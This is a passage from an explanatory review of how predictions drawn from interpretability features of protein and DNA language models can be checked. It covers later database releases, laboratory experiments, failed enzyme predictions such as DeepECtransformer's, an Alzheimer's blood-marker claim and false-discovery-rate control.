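Škunca, Altenhoff and Dessimoz (2012), in *Quality of Computationally Inferred Gene Ontology Annotations*, applied the same idea to predictions already in the database. Every Gene Ontology annotation has an *evidence code* that records the type of evidence behind it. More than 98% of annotations at the time were *electronic*, meaning a program had assigned them without a curator's oversight. Škunca and colleagues compared releases three years apart, covering 193,027 gene products from 12 well-studied organisms.

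An electronic annotation counted as confirmed if a new experimental annotation gave the same term or a more specific one. It counted as rejected if a new experimental annotation had the qualifier NOT, meaning that the protein lacks the function, or if the electronic annotation had disappeared from the later release. Annotations that stayed unchanged did not count. The two main measures were

reliability = confirmed / (confirmed + rejected)

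coverage = new experimental annotations predicted earlier / all new experimental annotations

From January 2008 to January 2011, electronic annotations had an average reliability of 0.52, while annotations that curators had inferred without direct experimental evidence scored 0.33. Much of the gap came from mouse annotations that the database had removed because of doubts about some of the source papers. When Škunca and colleagues left out the evidence code those annotations carried, the curators' score rose to 0.58. Removals can also reflect policy changes, as with one source of annotations for microbial proteins that scored poorly because its maintainers had switched to more conservative rules.

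Reliability is not a useful measure for features, because a feature's predictions were never in the database for curators to remove. Only a NOT annotation could count against them, and those are rare. In the zinc illustration, the feature would probably have 12 confirmations and no rejections, for a reliability of 1. The controls, with two confirmations, would also score 1, so a comparison of confirmation counts is needed to tell the lists apart. Coverage can still be used. If 60 proteins in the whole database gained the zinc annotation between t0 and t1, and the feature had predicted 12 of them, its coverage would be 20%.

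### How CAFA runs now

*On the state of protein function prediction* (Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues, 2026) reports on the fourth round, which had the longest wait so far. Over five years, 46,205 proteins gained annotations that were used to score 148 methods. The rankings were stable over the years for proteins that had started without experimental annotations in the branch being predicted. A short wait may therefore be enough to rank methods that make thousands of predictions, but it could easily leave a single feature with no confirmed predictions.

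The fifth round moved to Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. In *Advances in Protein Function Prediction from the Fifth CAFA Challenge*, De Paolis Kaluza, Ramola and colleagues (2026) found that the fifth round's methods were more accurate than those of all earlier rounds. They attributed the improvement to protein language models, predicted structures and the growth of experimental annotations. The sixth round opened on Kaggle in October 2025 with $50,000 in prizes (Friedberg 2025, *The Sixth Critical Assessment of protein Function Annotation*).

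Scoring now continues between rounds. *LAFA* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that evaluates prediction programs with each release of UniProt's Gene Ontology annotations, roughly every eight weeks. The programs run offline in sealed software containers, so they can't look up annotations added after t0. The first trial used 7,401 proteins that gained experimental annotations between September 2025 and March 2026. Phan and colleagues generated the predictions after those annotations had been added, but with programs trained on earlier ones.

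Methods do much worse at adding terms to proteins that already have some experimental annotations in the same branch of Gene Ontology than at annotating proteins that have none. PROTEA's developers report that their system scored 0.477 in LAFA on proteins with no experimental annotations and 0.215 on the partly annotated ones, while a competing system fell from 0.428 to 0.230. Predictions based on features extracted from well-studied proteins will often be of the harder kind, because the proteins that activate those features already have other annotations.

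When releases are frequent, researchers may also be tempted to check the lift at each one and stop when it looks good. With five evenly spaced checks, each at the 5% level, a useless feature would pass at least once about 14% of the time.

### The open-world problem

A protein may have a function that its database entry doesn't list. This is the *open-world* problem, and it affects any score that counts unconfirmed predictions as errors. *ProteInfer, deep neural networks for protein functional inference* (Sanderson, Bileschi and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example. Chimpanzees and bonobos have an identical version of the protein apolipoprotein A-II, but Swiss-Prot had 143 Gene Ontology terms for the chimpanzee protein, counting the more general terms they imply, and 24 for the bonobo one. A feature computed from the sequence has the same activity on both. If it predicted a term listed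 only for the chimpanzee protein, a score that treats missing terms as negatives would mark the prediction right for the chimpanzee and wrong for the bonobo.

Waiting longer leaves fewer predictions undecided, but many proteins may go unstudied for decades. NOT annotations provide real negatives where they exist. A 2020 conference abstract from ISCB, a professional society for computational biology, describes a benchmark that makes these annotations much more informative and could supplement the one used by CAFA.

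The release test can still produce evidence against a prediction. If 30 of 200 predicted proteins and 28 of 200 controls gained the annotation, the lift would be 1.07, with a confidence interval from about 0.7 to 1.7. That would be a good reason to doubt that the feature marks zinc binding. If no protein on either list gained the annotation, we would learn almost nothing.

### Popular proteins

The lift is misleading if biologists study the proteins on one list more than those on the other. Experimental annotations are concentrated in a few model organisms. In CAFA's second round, over 80% of the bacterial and archaeal proteins without earlier annotations came from two species, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

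Suppose a feature is unrelated to zinc but fires mostly on *E. coli* proteins, which make up 60% of its predictions and 10% of the controls. If 8% of *E. coli* proteins and 0.5% of the others gain a zinc annotation by t1, the confirmed shares are 5% for the predictions and 1.25% for the controls. The feature would have a lift of 4 only because biologists study *E. coli* so much.

Matching by species would remove this effect, but some proteins within a species also attract more attention than others. Researchers can check for this by counting how many unrelated annotations each list gained. If the predictions also gained four times as many annotations for cell division, the zinc result probably reflects this extra attention.

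A single large experiment can have a similar effect, because it may give the same term to hundreds of genes at once. The laboratory screens in CAFA's third round led to new annotations for more than 1,000 genes. As with near-duplicate sequences, nine confirmed predictions about closely related proteins are little more evidence than one if all nine confirmations come from the same paper.

### Labels that come from other predictions

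A new annotation may itself be a prediction. If a program adds the zinc annotation after t0 because of an InterPro signature, no one has measured whether the protein binds zinc. If the signature and the feature respond to the same residues, as may be the case for the Nudix motif, using the annotation to confirm the feature's prediction is circular.

Sanderson and colleagues describe a bacterial protein for which two resources gave the same wrong answer. UniProt listed it as an enzyme that splits both inosine and uridine, and InterPro's search tool made the same prediction. Their network, ProteInfer, predicted an enzyme specific to uridine, in line with the findings of a large genetic study. A release test that accepted electronic labels would have counted the wrong prediction as confirmed.

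Researchers therefore filter the new annotations by evidence code. Škunca and colleagues accepted six codes for direct experimental evidence, including direct assays, mutant phenotypes and physical interactions. Jiang and colleagues accepted those six and two more that Škunca and colleagues class as non-experimental, one for statements traceable to an author and one for inferences by a curator. The stricter list seems better for testing features, even though it leaves fewer confirmations. Researchers also need to exclude annotations that a curator inferred from sequence similarity, because the curator may have relied on the same resemblance that the feature detects.

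Swiss-Prot contains many proteins annotated only by electronic tools, as Sanderson and colleagues point out, so restricting the test to it does not replace this filter. ProteInfer recovered 85% of all Gene Ontology annotations in their test proteins. When they excluded electronic annotations, it recovered 75% for molecular function and about 60% for the other two branches. Including electronic annotations can therefore make results look better.

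The same problem arises if a protein already has an electronic zinc annotation at t0 and an experiment later confirms it, because the feature has added nothing to the electronic annotation. LAFA includes a baseline that predicts every non-experimental annotation present at t0. Researchers can compare the feature with this baseline or restrict their list to proteins with no zinc annotation of any kind at t0.

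### Information from after t0

Choosing a t0 several years ago and comparing the predictions with today's database avoids the wait, but it works only if nothing behind the predictions dates from after t0. ESM-2 learned from sequences without functional labels, so later annotations can't have entered through its training, but they could have entered when Simon and Zou chose among their dictionaries by agreement with Swiss-Prot, or when Claude used Swiss-Prot records to describe the features. A recent language model may also have been trained on papers published after t0. Cutting off internet access, as Phan and colleagues do, prevents new lookups but can't remove what the model learned in training.

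Even a true forward test can confirm a finding that was already published. Proteins gain annotations when biologists publish new findings and when curators catch up with old papers. Sanderson and colleagues cite an estimate that Swiss-Prot's curators capture about 35% of the information they could in theory extract from the literature. If the supporting paper is older than t0, the feature found a label that was missing from the database. If the experiment took place after t0, the feature may have predicted something nobody knew. Researchers should therefore record the dates of both the supporting paper and the annotation.

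De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues examined the fifth CAFA round using a strict set of unpublished annotations, which participants presumably couldn't have found in the literature. Phan and colleagues propose a private set of newly curated annotations for LAFA, which would let researchers score a new method immediately. Such a set would work just as well for testing features.

### Patterns that have no term yet

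All of these tests need an annotation that exists at t0. An unrecognised regularity has none, so researchers can't confirm its predictions however long they wait. The usual scoring rules make this worse; Škunca and colleagues, for example, considered only terms present in both releases. That is sensible for measuring reliability, but it excludes every concept that biologists named between the two.

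A different version of the test would use those new concepts. At t0, researchers save the list of proteins on which each unmatched feature fires, without predicting a label. At t1, they look for overlap between these lists and the proteins assigned to each term or family created since t0. Suppose a feature fired on 80 of 50,000 proteins, and a new family includes 60 of the same 50,000, of which 45 are on the feature's list. Precision is 0.56, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.64, which is high enough for a match by Simon and Zou's threshold.

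Chance would produce an overlap of about 0.1 proteins, so it can't explain an overlap of 45. A more likely problem is that proteins in a new family often have similar sequences, so any method that groups similar sequences would find the family. Researchers should therefore cluster the proteins with standard tools at t0 and check whether any cluster matches the new family equally well. They also choose the best match out of thousands of features after the family appears, which inflates its F1. They can correct for this by using half of the family to choose the feature and the other half, with less similar sequences, to score it.

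A term can also be new to a database but long familiar to biologists. If Swiss-Prot introduced an annotation for the hexapeptide beta helix next year, f/8386 would probably match it, although biologists have long known this fold. The match would count as an anticipated discovery only if biologists first described the concept after t0.

### Existing lists that could be tested

No published study appears to have applied either version of the test to dictionary features. The evaluations described earlier compare features with a single state of the database.

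One candidate for this test is the list of 491 missing CATH labels that Silberg and colleagues identified in 2025. Researchers could check a later CATH release to see how many of the proteins have received the predicted topology. Because CATH relies partly on computational comparisons, the most convincing confirmations would come from structures that biologists solved by experiment after the list appeared.

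Biohub's descriptions of the 16,384 ESMC features would allow a larger test. Hu and colleagues count 2,984 features for ligand-binding sites and 1,189 for catalytic functions, and many of these probably correspond to a Gene Ontology term that an experiment could confirm. The 967 features for compositional bias, such as stretches rich in one amino acid, would be much harder to test this way because Gene Ontology doesn't cover composition.

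## Testing predictions by experiment

An experiment can test a pattern that curators have not examined or that has no database term. Researchers first have to state what would be different in a protein, a cell or a patient if the pattern were real. Then they need a measurement whose result would depend on whether the pattern is real.

### From a feature to an experiment

Suppose an unmatched feature fires on a loop with two cysteines in some uncharacterised bacterial proteins, and researchers suspect that these loops bind zinc. They could purify the protein that activates the feature most strongly and test whether it binds zinc. But a positive result would fit other explanations. Many loops with two cysteines may bind zinc whether or not the feature fires on them, or the feature may mark a group of bacteria whose proteins often bind zinc for reasons unrelated to the loop.

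Researchers can separate these explanations by testing two sets of proteins. The first set contains proteins that activate the feature but come from outside the usual group of bacteria. The second contains proteins that come from the usual group and have a loop with two cysteines but don't activate the feature.

| What determines zinc binding | Active proteins from other bacteria | Silent proteins from the usual bacteria |
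|---|---|---|
| The pattern the feature marks | Most bind zinc | Few bind zinc |
| Any loop with two cysteines | About the same share as the silent set | About the same share as the active set |
| The group of bacteria | Few bind zinc | Most bind zinc |

The silent proteins serve as negative controls, so they should match the active ones in length and stability. A protein that falls apart in the tube won't hold zinc, whatever its sequence. The person measuring the zinc shouldn't know which set each protein belongs to. A protein known to bind zinc should go through the same procedure, to show that the method can detect binding.

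With 12 proteins in each set, the researchers might decide beforehand that the hypothesis passes if at least six more active proteins than silent ones bind zinc. Even if half of all these proteins bound zinc regardless of the feature, a gap that large would occur only about 1% of the time. The researchers should also decide beforehand how to treat misfolded proteins, because otherwise they may be tempted to exclude an active protein as misfolded once they see that it doesn't bind zinc.

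Mutations allow a similar comparison within one protein. The researchers could replace a cysteine in the loop in one version of the protein, and in another replace an amino acid outside the loop that ESM-2 scores as equally hard to replace. If only the first mutation stops zinc binding, the loop matters for binding. If both do, the mutations may have unfolded the protein.

### Using experiments that already exist

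Laboratory work is slow, so researchers often test features against existing measurements, as Kendiukhov did with gene knockdowns. Such data can refute a prediction as well as new data can. But researchers can see the answers while they choose the analysis, so they may pick the scoring rule that gives the best result.

*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* uses data from deep mutational scans, in which biologists make thousands of variants of a protein, usually with one amino acid changed in each, and measure how well each variant works. The study extracted features from ESM-2's activity on unmutated proteins and kept those that matched annotations such as "kinase domain" or "ATP binding site". For each variant, it then counted the positions where the mutation had weakened a feature. Variants with more of these positions had lost more function in the scans.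 The method used no scan data for training.

In five assays of kinase activity, the silenced positions were concentrated in the kinase's subdomain IX. Biochemists already knew that damage there severely impairs the enzyme, so the features correctly identified a region important to its activity.

However, a harmful mutation may disturb ESM-2's activity throughout the protein and silence many features. The count would then measure general disruption, which protein language models can already estimate without a dictionary. A stricter test would compare pairs of variants that ESM-2 rates as equally damaging, where only one variant in each pair silences the feature.

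This comparison would also work for unmatched features, because it doesn't require a label. If the variants that silence such a feature lose more function than their partners, the feature probably marks something that matters for the protein's function. The scan wouldn't identify what the feature marks, but it would justify a more specific experiment.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design* (2025) examines whether ESM-2's features help predict protein variants' performance when only a few measurements are available, and whether steering the features helps design better variants. Success would make the features useful to engineers, but a combination of many features can predict performance well even if none of them corresponds to a distinct biological pattern.

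### Breaking and repairing a structure

One of the clearest experiments on a pattern learned by a neural network concerns RNA splicing. Cells copy a gene into RNA, then cut the copy up and join pieces called exons, sometimes skipping one. For *Deciphering RNA splicing logic with interpretable machine learning*, Liao, Sudarshan and Regev (2023) built more than 300,000 artificial genes that were identical except for a middle exon of 70 random letters. They put these genes into human HeLa cells and measured how often the cells included each middle exon.

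They then trained a network they had designed to be readable. It consists of filters, small pattern detectors that slide along the sequence. Each filter adds some strength towards inclusion or skipping, and the difference between the two totals determines the prediction. These filters are parts of the network itself, so no dictionary was involved.

Most filters matched known splicing signals, but two that favoured exon skipping did not. Both reappeared when Liao and colleagues retrained the network with different random seeds and data splits.

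One of the two features detected short stem loops, in which the RNA folds back and forms five to seven base pairs rich in G and C. The exon might be skipped because of this structure or because of the particular letters in it. To find out which, Liao and colleagues broke a pair by changing one letter on one side of the stem. In a second version, they changed the partner letter on the other side instead. A third version had both changes, so the two new letters paired and restored the stem.

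If the structure causes skipping, each single change should increase inclusion and the double change should return it to its original level. If the letters themselves matter, the double change should disrupt the signal at least as much as a single change. The results matched the structural explanation in all five exons tested. Liao and colleagues also chose mutations that barely affected the other filters, so a familiar splicing signal is unlikely to have produced the result.

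The other filter detected long stretches with few Gs. Changing a single C to a G in such a stretch increased inclusion of all four exons tested. The pattern has therefore passed a laboratory test, and Liao and colleagues know of no earlier description of it, so it is a good candidate for new knowledge.

The evidence for the G-poor stretch is weaker than for the stem loops, because this experiment had no repair step. The new G might have created an inclusion signal that the network had not learned. Changing the same C to an A would be a useful comparison, because the stretch would still be poor in G and the exon should still be skipped.

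Liao and colleagues also don't know the mechanism. They suggest that an unidentified protein may bind these stretches, or that the stretches may alter the physical distance between the two ends of the exon. The network predicted splicing well in other cell lines and in datasets built around natural exons. These results make it less likely that its rules apply only to random sequences in HeLa cells, but they don't test the two new filters separately.

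### Spacing rules in DNA

BPNet, the network on which McAnany and colleagues built their nucleosome model, is an earlier example. Avsec and colleagues (2021) trained it to predict where proteins bind DNA in mouse embryonic stem cells. They analysed the trained network, again without a dictionary, and found that the protein Nanog prefers binding motifs spaced at multiples of about ten letters. DNA makes a full turn roughly every ten letters, so motifs with this spacing lie on the same side of the helix.

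Avsec and colleagues also found that some proteins help others to bind more than they are helped in return. They supported this by using CRISPR to change single letters inside motifs in the cells' DNA and measuring binding again. These edits show whether a neighbouring protein depends on the edited motif, but they don't change the distance between motifs, so they are only indirect evidence for the spacing rule.

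A direct test would be to insert letters between two motifs. Five extra letters would put the motifs on opposite sides of the helix, and ten would bring them back to the same side. If binding depends on the motifs being on the same side, it should be weaker with five extra letters than with ten. If only distance matters, binding should be weaker with ten.

A different kind of analysis does support the spacing rule. *MEPP* describes a statistical method that examines how the position of one motif relates to binding at another. Applied to more than three million DNA sequences, the method showed that the effect of nearby Sox2 motifs on Nanog binding rises and falls about every ten letters. This periodicity was harder to see in simple counts of Sox2 motifs, which suggests that it has more to do with binding than with how often the motifs occur. A quirk of BPNet can't explain the agreement, but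 the data again came from mouse embryonic stem cells, so this is existing evidence from the same biological system, not a new experiment.

Many researchers have since used BPNet and its relatives to propose rules, and much of this work consists of computer experiments on the model. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* (2026) is a partial exception, because it trained separate models on data from normal immune cells and from cells without the gene *MORC3*. The researchers then simulated inserting between 1 and 35 copies of one motif into DNA sequences. With many copies, the model of normal cells predicted that the DNA would become less accessible, while the model of cells without *MORC3* did not. The gene was missing in real cells, but the effect of adding copies is a prediction, which biologists could test by inserting the same numbers of copies into the DNA of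 living cells.

New data don't always test a prediction either. *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* mapped where five proteins bind in stem cells from early mouse embryos, then trained BPNet on the maps to find combinations of motifs. Because the model learned from these measurements, testing the combinations would require further measurements, such as binding after a motif has been mutated.

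*ChromBPNet* reports a similar rule for the paired motifs of the proteins FOS and TEAD. The model predicts that, at certain spacings and orientations, the two motifs together open up the DNA by more than the sum of their separate effects. In *Synergistic and antagonistic activities of IRF8 and FOS enhancer pairs*, another group used the same model to identify which proteins bind a set of DNA switches. They caution that these assignments still need experimental validation because related proteins have very similar motifs. McAnany and colleagues went further by mutating the DNA near *PHO5* in living yeast cells.

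### Screening every gene

Researchers who test only the predictions they find most convincing learn little about the rest. Whole-genome screens avoid this problem. In CAFA's third round, Zhou and colleagues used mutants from across the genomes of the yeast *Candida albicans* and the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. They recorded which mutants had trouble forming biofilms, the sticky layers in which microbes live, and also measured movement in the bacterium. In fruit flies, they tested a smaller set of genes for a role in long-term memory.

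A screen gives a result for every gene it covers, so researchers can identify wrong predictions as well as right ones, even for genes without annotations. The predictions in CAFA came from complete prediction methods, but researchers could use the same data to test the features in a dictionary. They would check whether genes whose proteins activate a feature affect biofilms more often than matched genes whose proteins don't.

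A screen can still give misleading results, because a mutant that grows slowly will produce less biofilm even if the missing gene has nothing to do with biofilms. Comparing only mutants that grow equally well would reduce this problem. Restoring the gene would show whether the defect was caused by its loss or by some other change in the mutant.

### Dictionary features and the laboratory

Very little laboratory work has started from a dictionary feature. Adams et al. used features of ESM-2 to recover known sequence patterns that affect a protein's heat stability or its location in the cell. This is a sensible check on the method, but their proposals for features of unknown function are still hypotheses. To test one about heat stability, biologists could mutate the amino acids on which the feature fires and measure the temperature at which the protein unfolds. They would compare the results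 with those of mutations at equally conserved positions where the feature does not fire.

Gujral, a researcher quoted in MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, also expects that biologists could learn new things by looking inside models once they are much more powerful.

Biohub makes stronger claims for ESMC, and its May 2026 release included laboratory results. Its researchers designed proteins to bind five targets important in cancer and immunology. Depending on the target, 36–88% of the compact designs and 15–29% of the antibody-derived designs bound in the laboratory. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) adds that the binders for one target, PD-L1, restored signalling in T cells by blocking the same pathway that approved cancer drugs block.

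These successful experiments tested the design system, in which Biohub ran its structure predictor, ESMFold2, in reverse to produce the designs. The binders would have worked just as well if every feature in the ESMC dictionary had the wrong description, so their success provides no evidence about unmatched features.

The claims that do involve features come from the ESM Atlas. One concerns proteins that cut DNA at a place specified by a guide RNA. The atlas groups bacterial CRISPR enzymes with Fanzors, which do a similar job in organisms with cell nuclei, even though their sequences have little in common. In the interview with Benchling, Candido says the group also contains many new systems. Biologists already knew what Fanzors do, so their grouping with CRISPR enzymes is a check on the atlas, and only the new systems are predictions.

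Biologists could test a candidate protein by combining it with its guide RNA and checking whether it cuts matching DNA. It should stop cutting if they replace the guide with one that doesn't match, or disable the amino acids thought to do the cutting. Finding the right guide may be difficult, and with the wrong one even a working enzyme would appear inactive. Proteins from neighbouring groups in the atlas would be suitable negative controls.

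Candido's other example is TMEM65, a protein in the inner mitochondrial membrane. He says that the atlas revealed its similarity to ion transporters, and that recent studies have since confirmed this by identifying it as a sodium-calcium exchanger. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the October 2025 review *Calcium Signaling and Cardiac Adaptation to Stress* had already described experiments linking TMEM65 to this exchange, seven months before Biohub released the atlas. According to *Loss of TMEM65 in mice causes mitochondrial disease mediated by mitochondrial Ca2+*, researchers had proposed the protein as a possible calcium transporter even earlier, while searching for a different one.

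Candido also says that Biohub built ESMC about a year and a half before the interview, and the network learned only from sequences. It may therefore have represented the similarity before the experiments appeared. But a representation becomes a prediction only when somebody reads it out and records the date. Without such a record, the TMEM65 case shows only that the atlas agrees with published results.

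Biologists also disagree about what TMEM65 does. *Molecular mechanisms of mitochondrial Ca2+ exchanger NCLX* describes one study in which TMEM65 works through another protein, NCLX, and two in which it moves calcium itself. Similarity to transporters fits the second view better but doesn't prove it. A direct test would be to put purified TMEM65 into artificial membranes without NCLX and measure whether sodium drives calcium across them.

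The notes to Latent Space's *ESM*, a podcast with Biohub's head of science, go further and describe finding novel features that predict unknown biology, but they give no data for this claim.

### A blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

The best-documented claim based on dictionary features concerns Alzheimer's disease. Blood contains short fragments of DNA from dying cells. The company Prima Mente trained a network called Pleiades on human DNA, including such fragments, and used its representations to distinguish people with Alzheimer's from healthy controls. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes the search for the signals behind these predictions.

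Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of Pleiades and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis of Alzheimer's. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragment. This surprised them because earlier work had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, a chemical modification of DNA, but not to fragment length.

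Researchers already study fragment length as a way to detect cancer early, so the features involved a familiar quantity. As with the tumour adipose feature, the claimed discovery is a link between a disease and something experts can measure.

To test the link without the network, Goodfire calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome. From these 2,478 candidates, the researchers kept the 11 that were selected in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the training data. They fitted a simple classifier and applied it to 25 people from a separate cohort:

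| Information used | AUROC in the separate cohort | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The fragment-length result is promising, but its interval extends almost down to chance. The advantage over methylation is also uncertain. If the two estimates had independent errors, a gap of 0.23 or more in either direction would occur about 16% of the time even with no true difference. But both estimates come from the same people, so comparing the two classifiers person by person would be a better test.

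Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may track the disease or may correlate with how the data were collected. For example, delays in processing a blood sample can change the DNA in it. The researchers reduced this risk by ranking the regions within each person, so a change that affected all regions equally would not alter the ranking. A change that shortened fragments more in some regions than in others still could.

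They also tried the classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it performed at chance (0.51). They suggest that the signal may therefore be specific to Alzheimer's, but a classifier that failed to transfer to another dataset would also perform at chance.

Goodfire's summary page, *Life Sciences*, calls this the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model. That is too strong for a classifier tested on 25 people. So far, the experiment supports only the claim that fragment length carried some information about the diagnosis in one small cohort. The link between fragment length and the biology of the disease is still a proposal.

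Goodfire says studies in larger cohorts are under way. In the most useful study, researchers would fix the 11 measures and the classifier in advance, then process blood from patients and controls the same way on the same days. With 250 people instead of 25, and a similar mix of patients and controls, the interval would shrink from about ±0.2 to about ±0.06.

### Enzyme predictions that failed

A few positive assays can make a much larger set of predictions look reliable. In *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers*, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained a network, DeepECtransformer, to predict a protein's EC number, a four-part code for the reaction an enzyme catalyses. The last part usually specifies the exact substrate. The network assigned EC numbers to 464 *E. coli* genes that the researchers treated as unannotated. They tested three of the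 proteins in the laboratory, and all three had the predicted activity. The predictions came from the network's output, not from dictionary features.

Even if Kim and colleagues had picked the three at random, three successes out of three would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, at the usual 95% confidence level. de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, checked 453 of the predictions by hand against databases and published papers:

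| Result of the check | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already had the function | 136 |
| Correct, but less precise than UniProt | 27 |
| Correct and missing from UniProt | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Contradicted by published evidence | 119 |
| Same EC number wrongly repeated for different proteins | 126 |

Altogether, 245 predictions (54%) conflicted with the evidence, and 166 (37%) were correct. Most of the correct predictions were already known. UniProt listed 136 of them, 121 with the identical EC number, and 87% of those 121 were in the database version that supplied the network's training data.

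Knowledge of the whole organism made some of the errors easy to recognise. The network labelled the protein YjhQ as an enzyme that makes mycothiol, a molecule that *E. coli* doesn't produce. It gave YrhB the function of QueD, another *E. coli* enzyme. But mutants without QueD lack that activity entirely, so YrhB can't be supplying it.

Other errors involved *paralogs*, related proteins that arose through gene duplication and often have different functions. The network predicted that YegV adds phosphate to a particular sugar. YegV does belong to a family of sugar kinases, but another member, KdgK, has that role. The predicted EC number was probably wrong only in the last of its four parts.

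The repeated numbers were the largest group of errors. The network labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, although none of them resembles any histidine kinase family and experiments have shown that 8 have a different function. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that when the sequence contains too little information, the network assigns labels that were common in training.

The evidence against these 126 predictions is somewhat less direct, because it comes mostly from the families the proteins belong to. Without them, 119 predictions still contradict published evidence, compared with 3 that were both correct and new. A second group could usefully grade a random sample without seeing the first group's verdicts, but differences in judgement can't explain an imbalance this large.

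Kim and colleagues had also examined how their network makes predictions and concluded that it relies on functional motifs. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues used LIME, a method that estimates how much each amino acid influences a prediction. For correct predictions, a few amino acids stood out, often at known catalytic or conserved positions. For wrong predictions, the influence was almost flat along the sequence. Both findings can be true if the network uses motifs where it detects them and guesses elsewhere. However, the flat profiles are averages over many proteins, and averaging can hide peaks that lie at different positions in different proteins.

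Experiments have confirmed some enzyme predictions. *Opportunities and Challenges for Machine Learning-Assisted Enzyme Engineering* reports that another network, CLEAN, assigned the full EC number of little-studied halogenases with 87% accuracy in laboratory tests. That task was probably easier than predicting the functions of the *E. coli* proteins that still have no annotation, because the halogenases belonged to a known class of enzymes. Decades of ordinary searches and experiments have failed to explain those *E. coli* proteins.

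### Activity in a test tube and function in a cell

Of the three proteins that Kim and colleagues tested, de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues accept the predicted function only for YgfF, where a separate classification of its protein family supports it. They consider the prediction for YjdM uncertain and the one for YciO wrong, even though both proteins were active in the test tube.

YciO is a paralog of TsaC, an enzyme that catalyses the first step of a chemical modification of transfer RNA. The network predicted that YciO catalyses the same reaction, and purified YciO did. But TsaC was 20,000 times as fast. At the same enzyme concentration and under similar conditions, it made 2,800 nanomoles of product per litre per minute, while YciO made 0.14.

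Many enzymes can slowly catalyse reactions that play no part in their normal work. YciO and TsaC probably share an ancestor, and their active sites are still very similar, so YciO may have kept a trace of the ancestor's activity. YciO might also be slow because it needs a partner protein that was missing from the test tube. Contamination could also explain the result, since at these rates a YciO sample containing just 0.005% TsaC would produce the same signal. Researchers could test for this by disabling YciO's active site and purifying the altered protein in the same way. If the signal remained, it would have to come from something else in the sample.

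Genetic experiments test what the protein does in the cell. Researchers delete the gene and check whether the predicted product disappears, then put the gene back to see whether the product returns. They can also test whether the protein replaces the enzyme it supposedly resembles. In living cells, YciO doesn't perform TsaC's function. This is much better evidence about what YciO does than a weak reaction in a test tube, where researchers choose the ingredients and their concentrations.

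A deletion with no effect is harder to interpret, because another enzyme may do the same job. Researchers can then delete both genes or look for conditions in which the cell depends on the gene being tested.

A gene's position also provides clues to its function, since bacteria often keep genes that work together next to each other. In *E. coli*, the gene for YjdM lies beside a group of genes for breaking down phosphonates, which fits the activity Kim and colleagues found. But later genetic work refuted an early report linking YjdM to this process, and de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues, who examined nearly 12,000 related proteins, found that the gene is rarely near phosphonate genes in other species. An arrangement shared by many distantly related species is more informative than one seen in a single genome, which may be a coincidence.

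The same approach suggests a different function for YciO. In many species, its gene lies near the gene for an enzyme that trims ribosomal RNA. YciO also has a large, positively charged surface patch, absent in TsaC, that could bind RNA. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues infer that YciO may act on ribosomal RNA, though they stress that the question is far from settled.

Kim and colleagues claimed to have validated the enzymatic activities of the three proteins, and the assays support that narrower claim. The problem arises when a database records such an activity as the protein's function. A test of a dictionary feature could mislead in the same way. If a feature fires on both TsaC and YciO, it may have correctly detected the active site they share, but a positive assay would seem to confirm that the two proteins have the same function.

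## Selecting features to test and combining the results

A laboratory that can measure zinc in two dozen proteins can't test every unmatched feature in a dictionary. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes two dictionaries of 20,480 features each for a version of ESM-2 with 3 billion parameters. With Simon and Zou's scoring method, each dictionary had at most 2,677 matches between a feature and a Swiss-Prot concept, so at least 17,803 of its features (87%) matched no concept. Researchers usually browse such a list and pick out the features that look striking, but a list this long will contain some even if none of its features means anything.

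### How many hits chance produces

Suppose researchers test 10,000 features for a link with heat stability and accept every feature with a p-value below 0.01. If no feature has such a link, about 100 will still pass. If 50 features are linked and the test detects 40 of them, the researchers get about 140 hits, of which about 100 are false.

The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With a threshold of 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005, the chance of even one false hit is at most 5%, but many real links will fail too. Researchers who can tolerate a few false hits can instead control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false hits among all hits. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

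p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq/m

where m is the number of tests and q is the tolerated share. The k features up to that rank are the hits. With m = 10,000 and q = 0.1, 40 features can pass if the 40th smallest p-value is at most 0.0004. About 4 of 10,000 unrelated features would fall below 0.0004 by chance, which is 10% of the 40 hits.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled the same rate with *knockoffs*, decoy variables that imitate the correlations among the real features but have no link of their own to the outcome, in this case whether a film review was positive. A useless feature should score above its knockoff about as often as below it, so the number of features that score clearly below their knockoffs estimates the number of false positives. Of 512 features, 129 passed at q = 0.1. This threshold limits the average share of false positives over many repetitions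 of the procedure, so more than 10% of these 129 could be false, although Enkhbayar concludes that at most 10% are. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other features carry no relevant signal, but a useful feature can fail because another feature already carries the same information. The 512 were the most active features in a dictionary of 32,768, so rare features were not tested.

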